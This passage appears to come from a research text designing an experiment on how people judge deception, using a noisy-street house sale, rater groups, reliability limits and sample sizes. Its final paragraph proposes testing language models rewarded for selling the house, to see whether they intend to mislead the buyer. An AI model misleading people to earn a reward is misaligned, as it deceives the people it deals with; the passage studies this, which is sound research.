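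Raters could be split into three groups, each told more than the last. The first would read only the conversation. The second would also learn that the street is noisy and what the buyer ended up believing, and the third would also learn what the seller knew and wanted. Any difference between the second and third groups' ratings would come from this added information about the seller. Comparing the first two groups would show how much raters infer from the outcome. All three groups should answer the same question about how deceptive the seller was before saying what they think she intended, so that the second question doesn't influence the first.

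The researchers could then compare a formula that uses only effect with formulas that include intent as a gate, as an added term or in the other ways. They would choose the weights using some stories and test the formulas on others, such as the sale of a used car or advice about a diet. Testing on held-back ratings of the same stories would be weaker, because a formula could do well by fitting the peculiarities of one story.

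They would also need to know how far the raters agree with each other, because this limits how well any formula can do. If two raters' scores typically have a correlation of ρ, the highest correlation that a formula can expect with the average of k raters is

√( kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) )

When ρ is 0.4, the limit is 0.63 for single ratings, 0.88 for averages of five people's ratings and 0.96 for averages of twenty. An effect-based score that reached 0.60 with single ratings would already be near the limit, so adding intent could hardly improve it. If the score reached 0.60 with averages of twenty, there would be plenty of room for improvement.

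The experiment needn't be very large. If ratings of the same story have a standard deviation of one point, about 800 independent ratings from one group of raters, or 100 for each version, would give an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference in average rating between sellers who know the truth and sellers who don't. They would give the same chance of detecting that the effect of the seller's aim is 0.4 points larger when she knows the truth than when she is mistaken. Three groups of raters would need about 2,400 ratings. The 2024 study by Abdulhai and other colleagues collected 1,500.

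Written characters would be a sensible starting point, because the story can state what they know and want. With language models, an experimenter can control the information, for example by giving one seller an accurate noise survey and another a survey that wrongly describes the street as quiet. A reward for selling the house gives a model a reason to mislead the buyer, but doesn't guarantee that it is trying to. The experimenter could therefore repeat each conversation with the buyer's belief fixed in advance, and count the seller as intending to mislead only if it stops calling the street quiet. The human raters would see the original conversation, and the formula would use the result of the repeat.
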